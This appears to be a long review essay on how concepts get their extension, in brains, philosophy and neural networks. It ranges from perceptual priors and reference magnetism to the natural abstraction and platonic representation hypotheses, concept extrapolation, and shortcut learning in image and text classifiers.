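The expectation that light comes from above is one of these long-standing priors. It makes a disc that is brighter at the top look like a bump and one that is brighter at the bottom look like a dent. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, used people's judgements of shaded discs to work out where each person assumed the light was. The participants then touched discs whose felt shapes fitted a light 30 degrees from that position. Afterwards, their judgements by sight alone fitted a light that had moved part of the way towards the new position. The change also affected their judgements of how light or dark another object was, a task they had not trained on. The same researchers conclude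 in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* (2004) that people constantly adapt their priors as they interact with things.

*Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, a follow-up by Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), shows which experiences change the prior most. Eleven people saw the discs with one eye and then felt their shapes, and their assumed light direction shifted on the first day. Another eleven also felt the discs but saw them with both eyes, so depth cues revealed the true shape from the start. Their shift became statistically significant only in the last test of the second day. A third group never touched the discs and got the depth cues only occasionally, but learned about as much as the first. The researchers think people learn most when they first see the wrong shape and then discover their mistake.

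The shift was still measurable in the laboratory several days later, though the participants had returned to everyday surroundings lit mostly from above. They seem to have learned where light comes from in that laboratory, and their changed expectation carried over to a new task but apparently not to new surroundings. It is also unclear how many visual tasks share the prior. In *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, similar training changed the assumed light direction when people judged shapes, but not when they searched for one shaded object among others.

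### Can the framework fit any result?

A researcher who can choose any prior can explain almost any single judgement. The person who saw the cup at 1.6 when the signal was 8 may have had a prior with a mean of 0 and given the error a weight of 0.2. But a mean of −4.8 and a weight of 0.5 also give 1.6. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to keep the prior fixed and change the signal. A signal of 0 gives an estimate of 0 under the first explanation and −2.4 under the second.

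Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, argue that predictive processing as a whole has too much of this freedom. They first discuss a general version of the theory, which covers any system that adjusts a model in response to errors. For example, a female cricket moves towards a male's chirps. On the usual account, signals from her ears carry information about the sound, and feedback from elsewhere in her nervous system modulates them. A predictive-processing theorist can call the signals "errors" and the feedback "predictions", and every observation that supports the usual account will then support the predictive-processing account too.

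The layered version is more specific, since it requires separate units for predictions and errors and particular connections between them. Miłkowski and Litwin still think it fits too many possible brains. Some of its supporters argued that an object's identity gives no information about its location, so the brain should process the two separately, and said that the two known visual pathways, "what" and "where", confirmed this. In 2021 David Pitcher and Leslie Ungerleider presented evidence for a third pathway, which processes things like facial expressions and bodily movement. Nobody had derived this pathway from the theory beforehand, though a theorist can easily add social information to the list of things worth processing separately. The third pathway also overlaps with the "what" pathway, since both process faces.

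Theorists have the most freedom in choosing priors when they explain behaviour. Friston and colleagues cite the complete class theorem from statistics to argue that some set of priors makes any behaviour approximately optimal. They consider this useful because it lets a psychiatrist describe a patient's behaviour through the priors that would make it reasonable. Miłkowski and Litwin reply that a theory that can make any behaviour optimal rules none out. They add that the theorem may not support Friston's reading. Under the theorem, some Bayesian rule is as good as any other rule for a given problem, which does not mean that whatever a person does is optimal.

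Defenders of the layered theory say that its claim that the brain reduces errors by passing messages between levels is directly testable and already supported by studies of vision. Miłkowski and Litwin agree that the theory could meet counterexamples, but they think the evidence from neurons is still inconclusive. Their main criticism is that the theory places so few limits on the models people build with it. This seems right, but it counts less against a specific model such as Weiss and colleagues'. No value of that model's adjustable parameter would make it predict that people judge narrow rhombuses more accurately than fat ones, so that result would have refuted it.

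### From perception to thought

Even if predictive processing is right about perception, it may not explain concepts. Williams raises two objections. The first is that people can think about things of any size, duration or degree of abstraction, and can reason about them together, as in a single thought about an electron and a galaxy, or about a dog and the law of property. A model whose layers run from small, brief patterns to large, lasting ones has no obvious place for concepts that combine so freely. Second, Williams argues that the kinds of representation predictive processing describes can't capture the structure of thoughts. "The dog chased the sheep" and "the sheep chased the dog" contain the same concepts but are different thoughts, and anyone who can think one can think the other.

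Williams considers two possible responses. Supporters could keep the idea that the brain minimises prediction error and give up their specific claims about how it represents things. But those claims supply much of the theory's empirical content, so without them it would be even easier to fit to any result. Alternatively, supporters could say that thought only seems to have these features because people express it in language. Williams thinks there are good reasons to doubt this, and he does not see how it would solve the problem even if it were true.

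Some neuroscientists think that a concept is a network spread over many layers, from abstract ones down to those for sight, sound and movement, and that the task determines which parts become active. If so, "dog" doesn't have to occupy a single level, which partly answers the first objection. This view does not explain how "dog" and "sheep" can swap roles in a sentence.

### When a dog looks like a sheep

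Suppose someone takes a dog in a dark field for a sheep. The dog has caused an internal state that usually occurs when sheep are present. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and others asked what makes this a mistake, since the state might mean "sheep or dog at night", in which case the person has used it correctly. This is the disjunction problem, and it resembles the difficulty that regular mistakes in addition create for dispositional theories of meaning.

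Kiefer, in *Chapter 8*, explains how Hohwy's book *The Predictive Mind* (2013) tries to account for how a state can misrepresent its cause. Hohwy starts from proposals by Chris Eliasmith and Marius Usher, who say that a state represents whatever it depends on most strongly, on average, over all conditions. They measure this dependence by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, but simple counts are enough to illustrate the idea. Suppose that sheep cause the state 90 times by day and 5 times at night, and dogs cause it 8 times, always at night. Dogs are the more common cause at night, but sheep are the cause 95 times out of 103 overall, so the state means "sheep" and is in error the 8 times that dogs cause it.

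This depends on which conditions go into the average. If the person takes a job as a night watchman near a kennel, dogs may eventually become the most common cause of the state. The state would then mean "dog", and earlier mistakes would become correct applications, even though the person still responds to a pale shape in the dark in the same way.

On Hohwy's own account, a misperception reduces prediction error in the short term but undermines its reduction in the long term. When a person mistakes a dog for a sheep at night, the brain settles on "sheep" because that best explains the signals at that moment. But the mistake leads to worse predictions later. The person may expect to find sheep in that field the next day, and may become more likely to make the same mistake on another night. The account also gives some reason to reject "sheep or dog at night" as the meaning, because a person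 who expected only "sheep or dog" could not predict whether the animal would bleat or bark.

Kiefer objects that some misperceptions never lead to any later error, since the person might leave the field and never think about the animal again. Eliasmith had raised the case of a person who dies straight after the misperception. Kiefer suggests that a misperception need only increase the risk of later errors, given how the world actually is. Hohwy accepted a version of this in his reply, but conceded that much work remains on what would count as the long term and which possible errors matter. With this change, the theory relies on errors that would have happened in other circumstances, so it needs a way to determine which circumstances are relevant, much as Warren's account of meaning needs a way to determine which situations are normal.

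Hohwy suggests that all perception is misperception to some degree, since there is always some prediction error. Kiefer thinks this may go too far. Someone who gives four possibilities a probability of 0.25 each and then raises one to 0.75 may only have been undecided at first. But the other three probabilities have to fall, which looks more like correcting an earlier view than completing it.

Long-term prediction error also seems unable to settle some of the cases where speakers have no answer. Once the islanders know that aeroplanes fly and are not alive, they can predict aeroplanes' behaviour equally well whether or not they call them "aves", provided they adjust their other beliefs to match.

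Kiefer and Hohwy later proposed measuring misrepresentation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

D = Σ q(h) ln [q(h) / p(h | s)].

Here q(h) is the probability that the brain's quick approximation gives to hypothesis h, and p(h | s) is the probability that its generative model implies, given the signal s. Suppose the approximation gives "sheep" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while the generative model implies 0.6 and 0.4. Then D = 0.9 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.23. If the two agree, D is 0. The brain could in principle track D, because both sets of probabilities are its own. But suppose the animal is a dog, and the model also implies 0.9 for "sheep" because it has never dealt with dogs in the dark. D is then 0 even though the brain is wrong. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore discuss a second, objective measure, which depends on whether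 the representation corresponds to the facts. This measure matters when the model itself is wrong about a new case, because D detects only failures to follow the model.

An objective measure presupposes that the state is about the animal. Wiese approaches this using the philosopher Frances Egan's distinction between mathematical and cognitive content. A cash register has states that stand for numbers, which are their mathematical content. When a customer buys an apple and a pear, the same states also stand for the prices of the fruit, which are their cognitive content. In the example of the cup, the mathematical content of the estimate is the number 1.6. The formula would work equally well if that number were an estimate of a speed or a temperature.

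Egan holds that people assign cognitive content to suit the explanation they want. Wiese disagrees, but he accepts that the general mathematics of predictive processing does little to determine cognitive content, because other theories use much the same mathematics. More specific claims, such as those about what each layer does or how precision relates to attention, narrow the content further.

It is also hard to say which of its causes a state represents. A dog affects the light, the light affects the eye, and the eye affects the brain. Each step adds noise, so a state deep in the brain should carry more information about the eye than about the dog. Eliasmith excluded causes inside the system from what a state can represent, but Kiefer replies that this would prevent a brain from representing its own states directly. Hohwy answers that the signals from the eye change from moment to moment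 while the dog remains a dog, so a state in a high layer may follow the dog more closely than the eye. Attributing the signals to a cause nearer or more distant than the dog would lead to more errors over time.

As Hohwy says, this answer relies less on one-to-one links between states and causes than on how the whole model fits together. In his account, perception builds up a detailed description meant to pick out one object, guided by causes in the world. Kiefer instead suggests that outside causes explain how a representation arose and why it persists, while its relations to the rest of the model determine what it represents now. The state in the dark field would then mean "sheep" because of its connections with wool, bleating and flocks. The dog fits part of this description, since it is pale, four-legged and standing in a field, and Kiefer's suggestion leaves open how much of a description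 something must fit before the concept applies to it.

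## Whether the world's own kinds fix a concept's extension

Kripke's sceptic looked for the meaning of "plus" in a speaker's past behaviour and mental life. Some philosophers look for part of a word's meaning in the world instead. On their view, things already fall into kinds, and a concept correctly applies to a new case if that case belongs to the same kind as the earlier examples. A concept could then have a definite extension even if nothing inside the speaker or network that has it settles every case.

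### Natural properties as reference magnets

David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, roughly in the sense that things which share them really resemble one another. Being green is more natural than being grue. Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* sets out reference magnetism, the theory of meaning that grew from this idea. According to this theory, the correct interpretation of a language assigns meanings to its words in the way that best combines fit and eligibility. Fit is how well the resulting sentences match the way speakers are disposed to use them, and eligibility is how natural the meanings of the basic words are. If quus is a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to handle, both fit speakers' dispositions to use "plus" equally well, but the theory implies that "plus" means addition because addition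 is more natural.

The theory also answers an argument associated with Hilary Putnam. Suppose an interpreter swaps the dog Rex with the number 2 when assigning meanings to words. "Rex" now refers to the number 2, and "dog" applies to every other dog and, provided that Rex is a dog, to the number 2. "Rex is a dog" is still true in the same circumstances. If the interpreter adjusts the other words to match, every other sentence also keeps its truth conditions, so which sentences speakers accept or reject cannot count against the new interpretation. Reference magnetism rules out the new interpretation because being a dog is a more natural property than the one that interpretation assigns to "dog".

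Reference magnetism could settle the case of the islanders who had never seen an aeroplane. Their use of "aves" fits "bird" and "flying thing" equally well. If birds form the more natural group, since they share an ancestry, then "aves" meant birds all along, and an islander who calls an aeroplane an ave is mistaken. Jackman and Wilson, by contrast, both thought that nothing had settled the matter in advance. The theory is less helpful where fit and eligibility conflict. If a community has always called whales "fish", its usage fits a less natural group, and the theory doesn't specify how much fit to trade for eligibility.

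Natural meanings for words like "dog" may not be enough to fix reference. J. R. G. Williams points out that an interpreter could give "real number" its natural meaning but let "everything" range over only some of the numbers, chosen so that no sentence changes its truth value. Sud goes further, arguing that natural predicates leave the meaning of "something" radically indeterminate, given a weak assumption about what the language can express. Sud also argues that, under a slightly stronger assumption, the predicates become indeterminate too, so "dog" again lacks a definite extension. Sud responds by proposing that logical words also have more and less natural meanings. This would rescue the theory, but it is harder to see why one meaning of "something" would be more natural than another than to see why green is more natural than grue.

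Lewis may not have held the theory himself. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that Lewis raised it only for people who shared some of Putnam's assumptions. In Lewis's own theory, naturalness mainly affects which beliefs and desires we should attribute to a person.

Even if reference magnetism is true, it concerns only which classifications would be correct. A network that sorts images by background will still misclassify a dog on snow.

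### Kinds with a hidden structure

Putnam and Kripke gave a more specific account of words such as "water" and "gold". In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that its rivers and lakes contain a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew any chemistry, so a person on Earth and their double could have had the same thoughts about the liquid. Putnam held that their words still had different extensions, because "water" on Earth applied to whatever had the same underlying structure as the local samples, H₂O. An Earth traveller who called XYZ "water" would have been wrong, even if no one could have shown it at the time.

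Kripke argued similarly in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. He held that gold is the element with atomic number 79, so a yellow metal with a different structure is not gold. He also held that an animal that looked just like a tiger but had a reptile's insides would not be a tiger.

This account settles many cases that nobody has encountered. If Waismann's substance that emits a new radiation has atomic number 79, it is gold. A wolf cub and a robot toy differ from dogs in ancestry and genes, whatever they look like in a photograph. But the facts that make a label correct may then be missing from the network's input, so two identical photographs could require different labels.

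Samples alone don't fix a concept's extension, because any sample belongs to many kinds. A particular tiger is also a cat, a mammal and an animal, and the speaker must somehow intend one of these. Similarly, if every dog in a set of photographs labelled "dog" is a spaniel, the photographs fit both "dog" and "spaniel". Sometimes the samples have no single structure in common, as with jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. Even "water" doesn't follow chemistry exactly. Tea is over 99% H₂O and seawater only about 96.5%, yet people count seawater as water and usually not tea.

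Chairs have no hidden structure of this kind. They can be wood, steel or plastic, and have mostly a use and a rough shape in common. Putnam thought that even "pencil" might work like "water", since pencils could conceivably turn out to be organisms. Stephen Schwartz objected in 1978 that words for artefacts do not depend on a shared underlying nature. This seems right, because even if existing pencils turned out to be organisms, a factory could make an ordinary one the next day and it would still be a pencil. "Fair" is even less like "water". People can closely examine a disputed division of an inheritance without finding a hidden structure that settles whether it is fair, as being H₂O settles whether something is water.

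### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a broader account of why different minds might share concepts, which doesn't require a hidden structure. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he hypothesises that for most physical systems, the information relevant "far away" from the system has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. He also hypothesises that these low-dimensional summaries are exactly the high-level objects and concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same ones. In slides for a talk, he makes the weaker claim that most human concepts are summaries of this kind.

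A gas in a sealed container is the standard example. The motions of individual molecules soon become useless for predicting a distant part of the gas, but the temperature remains useful, and anyone can estimate it from any reasonably large portion.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob. Both make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

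- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

If Λ is natural, Alice can be sure that it is a function of whatever variable Bob uses, provided that his variable also satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must then contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, which includes Λ because Alice can determine Λ from either part alone. Conversely, Alice has this guarantee only if each part alone determines Λ, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable.

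The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again. The second batch is nearly always enough to tell which side came up more often in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

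Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. Where they do, we have two reasons to expect different learners to find them. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between a system's parts, so it suits a learner with limited capacity. Learners that cannot rely on any single observation also have reason to use it, because it is the largest variable that every part reveals.

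The theorem assumes that the agents already agree in their predictions, so it can't show that they will agree about cases outside the data they share. In the heart-transplant example, let X₁ be the signs from a patient's heart and X₂ the signs from their brain. In the earlier period, either set of signs showed whether a patient was dead. If the remaining details were independent of each other, "dead" was a natural latent. Alice could compute it from the heart and Bob from the brain, and their concepts would translate perfectly. But during a transplant, Alice's function returns "dead" and Bob's returns "alive".

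The problem remains even if we allow for small errors. If one in 10,000 patients with a sound brain has no heartbeat, the brain signs leave at most about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether the heart is beating. By this measure the two concepts are almost identical, but they disagree about every transplant patient.

### Words that serve human practices

*Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay GPT-4 generated with feedback from Chris Leong, objects that words get their meaning from social practices. It concludes that there is no fixed set of abstractions for every mind to find, because these practices vary and change.

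A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of land ownership. American law once held that a landowner owned everything above the land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, the law changed so that owners could not forbid flights. Nothing in the air marks the height at which ownership should end, and the change made sense because it allowed fast travel with little harm to landowners. Another commenter thinks a learner is more likely to recover "tree" than "justice" from the world alone. Game theory may contain natural concepts that resemble justice, but the human concept probably also depends on social instincts shaped by a long and accidental evolutionary history.

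Wentworth replied to the GPT-4 essay that words and concepts are not the same thing. One word can point to different natural abstractions in different contexts, and the hypothesis is about the abstractions. In the other discussion, he concedes that needs affect which abstractions people use. A tribe on an equatorial island, for example, may have no concept of snow. But he claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people's intuitive concepts of snow will not differ by an arbitrarily small amount. He thinks this explains how someone can learn a new word from a few examples without ruling out an enormous number of grue-like alternatives.

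The reply deals well with words that have several senses, but less well with landownership, where the concept itself changed to suit a new practice. And if a word can point to different abstractions, nature alone cannot determine which one it points to in a new case. When Hart's judge decides whether an electric wheelchair is a vehicle, there may be one natural category of things with wheels and another of things that endanger pedestrians. The judge chooses between them based on the purpose of the park rule. Wentworth's hypothesis could therefore be true of concepts even if the correct use of many words depends on what people use them for.

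### The platonic representation hypothesis

Whether different networks learn the same concepts is partly an empirical question. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato, who compared people's perceptions to shadows of a more real world.

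Networks store information in different coordinates, so researchers usually compare which inputs each network represents as similar. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture they found the 10 nearest pictures in the vision model, and for its caption the 10 nearest captions in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that come from the same picture-caption pairs in both models. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models were more similar to vision models, but the highest scores reached only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. The researchers leave open whether a score of 0.16 is strong agreement. Among 78 vision models compared separately, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more.

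They suggest three causes. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and a preference for simplicity narrows the choice further. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Certain learners then make the similarity of two items equal to their pointwise mutual information,

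log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))],

up to a constant. If two events each have probability 0.1 and occur together with probability 0.04, the value is ln 4, or about 1.39, for the pictures and for the captions alike. Real captions leave things out, so the argument does not strictly apply to them. It also makes similarity depend on how often things occur together, and those frequencies can change outside the training distribution.

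### Tests of convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks are unrelated. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs, and its score for unrelated networks increases with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Deeper networks have more pairs, so their best match is likely to score higher by chance.

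To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and rescaled each score so that zero meant no better than a high chance result. If that chance result is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. Over 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

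*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions how much the shared neighbours show. In a collection of about a thousand items, the nearest neighbour of a car may simply be the only other car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score between vision and language models for 10 neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars available, a vision model might pick one in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so enlarging a collection does not always lower the score that far. Agreement between vision and language was stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The two types of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the members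 of each category differently. Koepke and colleagues also ranked recent language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, and found that these models did not continue the rise in agreement that Huh and colleagues had reported.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because they test for different strengths of agreement. All the distances between items in a model can stretch without changing any item's neighbours, so two models may pass a test on neighbours and fail one on distances. They trace at least part of the drop in the larger collections to 10 neighbours covering a much smaller region there. They also found that the correction for choosing the best layers can remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA still rose with the size of the language model, so whether models converge on overall structure remains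 open.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise separates relations among items from exact distances. According to Shi and colleagues, it found agreement between models in the tree of shortest links that joins all the items, which would suggest shared large-scale structure. But about 88% of the shared links only joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

Similarity between networks may also have causes other than the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones (CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from their common architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the training text is another cause. Three of the four models it examined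 reliably grouped words for related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that look different. One would expect this if models learned which words appear together more readily than what the words mean.

### Agreement on unfamiliar cases

Two networks can agree perfectly on their shared data and disagree on other inputs. In the two-feature example, a network that represents only shape and a network that represents only background assign matching values to every training picture, so they score perfectly on any measure of similarity over those pictures, yet they group a dog on snow differently. Real networks share many more features than these two do, but a high score on familiar inputs cannot show which features they will rely on when those features no longer occur together.

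*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models converge on similar representations, using 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. On materials like those in their training data, models that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to the best model's, while the weak models' representations differed from one another. Models with the same training data had more similar representations than models with the same architecture.

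The researchers then gave the materials models large molecules unlike anything most of them had trained on. Nearly all performed poorly, yet their representations held almost the same information as one another and now grouped by architecture instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models relied on what their designs had in common and lacked features needed to describe the molecules. The representations agreed more on these molecules than on the familiar materials in overall structure, but less about nearest neighbours.

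Energy has a correct value that does not depend on human practices, so it should be a favourable case for the idea that different learners converge because they are learning about the same world. The models converged for this reason only where they had data. Outside that data, they were alike partly because they all lacked the same information, and a user who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

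*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* looked instead at how consistently image classifiers represent a single unfamiliar concept. The classifiers had no category for microscope images or for rangoli, a South Asian art form made of geometric and floral patterns. Their activations varied much more among pictures of the same unfamiliar type than among pictures of a familiar one, and they assigned the unfamiliar pictures to many unrelated categories. The networks did not group the rangoli pictures together, even though people can see that they belong together.

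If networks agreed on an unfamiliar case, that would not by itself establish what their shared concept is about. Networks that all classed a pale dog at night as a sheep might share a mistake, or they might share a concept that covers both animals. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the platonic hypothesis with this difficulty, known as the disjunction problem, and argues that without a stronger account of what fixes content, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation of reality.

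## Features that stand in for a concept during training

A shortcut, such as the background in the two-feature classifier, is a feature that separates the categories in training but is not what the concept is about. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher and co-author of the concept extrapolation paper that discussed death, thinks shortcuts come from confusing a category's definition with a test that only picks out its members.

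### Definitions and distinctions

An ostensive definition gives examples of a category, and the learner works out which new cases belong. Most children learn "dog" this way. Armstrong uses "distinction" to mean any test that separates a category from everything else in one environment. Having a Y chromosome distinguishes men from women fairly well, but Armstrong argues that it can't define maleness, because people knew what men were long before they knew about chromosomes.

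Plato supposedly defined humans as featherless bipeds, and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. This definition was enough to distinguish humans in Athens, where people rarely saw plucked birds. Armstrong points out that Plato never considered whether the chicken might be human. He already had a concept of a human that excluded it, so he added "with broad flat nails" to make the definition fit that concept.

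In a slightly simplified version of Armstrong's notation, E is the environment, all the objects a learner expects to meet, and S is a set of examples from E. S(E) is the natural category in E that contains those examples. If S is a few dogs, S(E) is every dog in E. The distinction d is a function that gives 1 for objects in S(E) and 0 for everything else in E. When the learner moves to a larger environment, E′, it can find the natural category in E′ that contains the examples, which is S(E′), or it can keep applying the test it used for d.

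Suppose that every dog in E is small and black, and nothing else is. The test "Is it small and black?" then sorts E perfectly. E′ also contains white poodles and small black rocks. Extending the concept correctly should include all the dogs, but the test counts the rocks as dogs and leaves out the poodles. Armstrong thinks neural networks typically fail out of distribution in this way, by learning a distinction when people wanted them to extend a definition.

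The contrast describes the failure well but doesn't explain how to avoid it. Within E, d and S(E) contain the same information, since anyone who has one can work out the other. Armstrong notes that many algorithms can compute the same d. "Small and black" is one, and a test for canine anatomy is another. They give different answers only in E′, so no one can tell from the examples which of them a network has learned. To call one of them the definition, a person must already know which extension is right.

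### Extending a concept in steps

Armstrong also argues that extending a concept in stages can produce a different concept from extending it all at once. In his example, E₀ contains only small black dogs, E₁ adds wolves and Saint Bernards, and E₂ adds every other kind of dog and animal. In E₁, a learner might group the wolves and Saint Bernards with the small black dogs. If it then treats the whole group as examples of the concept, it will arrive at "dogs and wolves" in E₂. A learner that went directly from E₀ to E₂ would see all the other breeds at once and could arrive at "dogs".

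This can happen with a simple rule. Each kind of animal is placed on a line by how much it differs from a small black dog, which is at 0. The Saint Bernard is at 4 and the wolf is at 6. The rule accepts anything within 5 of the average position of the kinds accepted so far.

| What the learner meets | First step | Second step | Final category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | Average 0: accepts the Saint Bernard, rejects the wolf | None | Dogs |
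| Saint Bernards, then wolves | Average 0: accepts the Saint Bernard | Average 2: accepts the wolf | Dogs and wolves |
| Wolves, then Saint Bernards | Average 0: rejects the wolf | Average 0: accepts the Saint Bernard, rejects the wolf | Dogs |

The original examples, the rule and the complete set of animals are the same in every row, but the results differ because the learner treats cases it has accepted as new examples. Extending the concept in steps gives the same result as extending it all at once only if these added examples don't change what the rule accepts later. A learner could avoid the problem by using only its original examples, but then it would learn nothing from later ones. Similarly, the verdict of Wilson's islanders on aeroplanes depended on whether they first saw one flying or parked.

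Armstrong mentions another possible outcome, in which the learner leaves Saint Bernards out in E₁ and ends up with "small dogs" in E₂. His notation does not quite allow this, because if S(E₁) again contains only the small black dogs, extending it to E₂ is the same as extending S. The learner must also remember that it rejected the Saint Bernards to arrive at "small dogs". One commenter similarly says that an adult who points at a dog in the street also tells the child that the other things there are not dogs.

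The notation allows for only one natural extension of a set of examples in each environment, but Armstrong acknowledges that there could be several. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says the everyday concept of temperature has two direct descendants, one that physicists define through energy and entropy and one that concerns how hot or cold people feel. By contrast, a car painted a new colour is obviously still a car, and he thinks Newtonian concepts such as inertial mass had only one real successor in relativity. He adds that physics may look tidy only because physicists discarded the alternatives.

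If there are several natural extensions, S(E′) does not pick out a single category. A network could then learn a different extension from the one its engineers intended, even if it learned the examples correctly. People use other knowledge to narrow the options. For example, someone who sees a dog for the first time already knows that animals are alive and persist from one day to the next. Armstrong's account includes this knowledge, so on his view the extension depends on the learner's background as well as on S.

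### Snow, newsgroups and elephant skin

A well-known example of a shortcut is a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the researchers deliberately built it to fail by hand-picking 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier on the outputs of an early layer of a pretrained network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

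The researchers tested whether people would notice that the classifier was relying on snow. They showed ten of its answers, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw an explanation of each answer, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss a shortcut, but it can't show how often networks learn one by themselves.

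A text experiment in the same paper is more informative on this point because nobody planted the shortcut. A classifier learned to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in an old newsgroup collection. It scored 94.0% on other posts from the collection but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. The posts contained features, such as authors' names, that were useful only within the collection. When the researchers removed many of these features, the score fell to 88.6% on the posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. A comparison on the original collection alone would therefore have favoured the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

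In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) tested whether ordinary image networks use texture as a shortcut for recognising objects. The networks had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard for training and comparing vision models. Geirhos and Michaelis made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. For that picture, a standard network gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan. People in the study relied much more on shape.

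A network with the same architecture learned to rely on shape when it was trained on a stylised version of the photographs, so the architecture did not force the preference for texture. Texture is a less obvious shortcut than snow because an elephant's skin has the same texture in any setting. It misleads the network only when something else has that texture.

### Did web-scale training close the gap?

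Researchers test for shortcuts by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs with its accuracy on unusual pictures of the same kinds of object. The difference used to be large. By one estimate, a network trained only on ImageNet that classifies 68% of ordinary photographs correctly would classify only 14% of sketches correctly. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 63% on the photographs and 42% on the sketches.

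CLIP might do well on sketches because it learned better concepts, or because its training data contained many sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found some support for the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* About 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public web collection used to train versions of CLIP, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A version of CLIP trained on LAION classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those with no close match.

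To find out how much this mattered, the researchers removed the similar images and retrained CLIP from scratch. For each test picture, they deleted every image in the web data that was more similar to it than its closest match in ImageNet's training set. Doing this for six test sets together removed about 12 million of 201 million images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after.

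| Test set | What it contains | All the data | Similar images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Ordinary photographs | 68.66 | 68.05 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A second set of ordinary photographs | 59.70 | 58.61 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 72.90 | 67.88 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 50.21 | 44.12 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions or from unusual angles | 43.99 | 44.39 |
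| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because an earlier network got them wrong | 23.33 | 22.15 |

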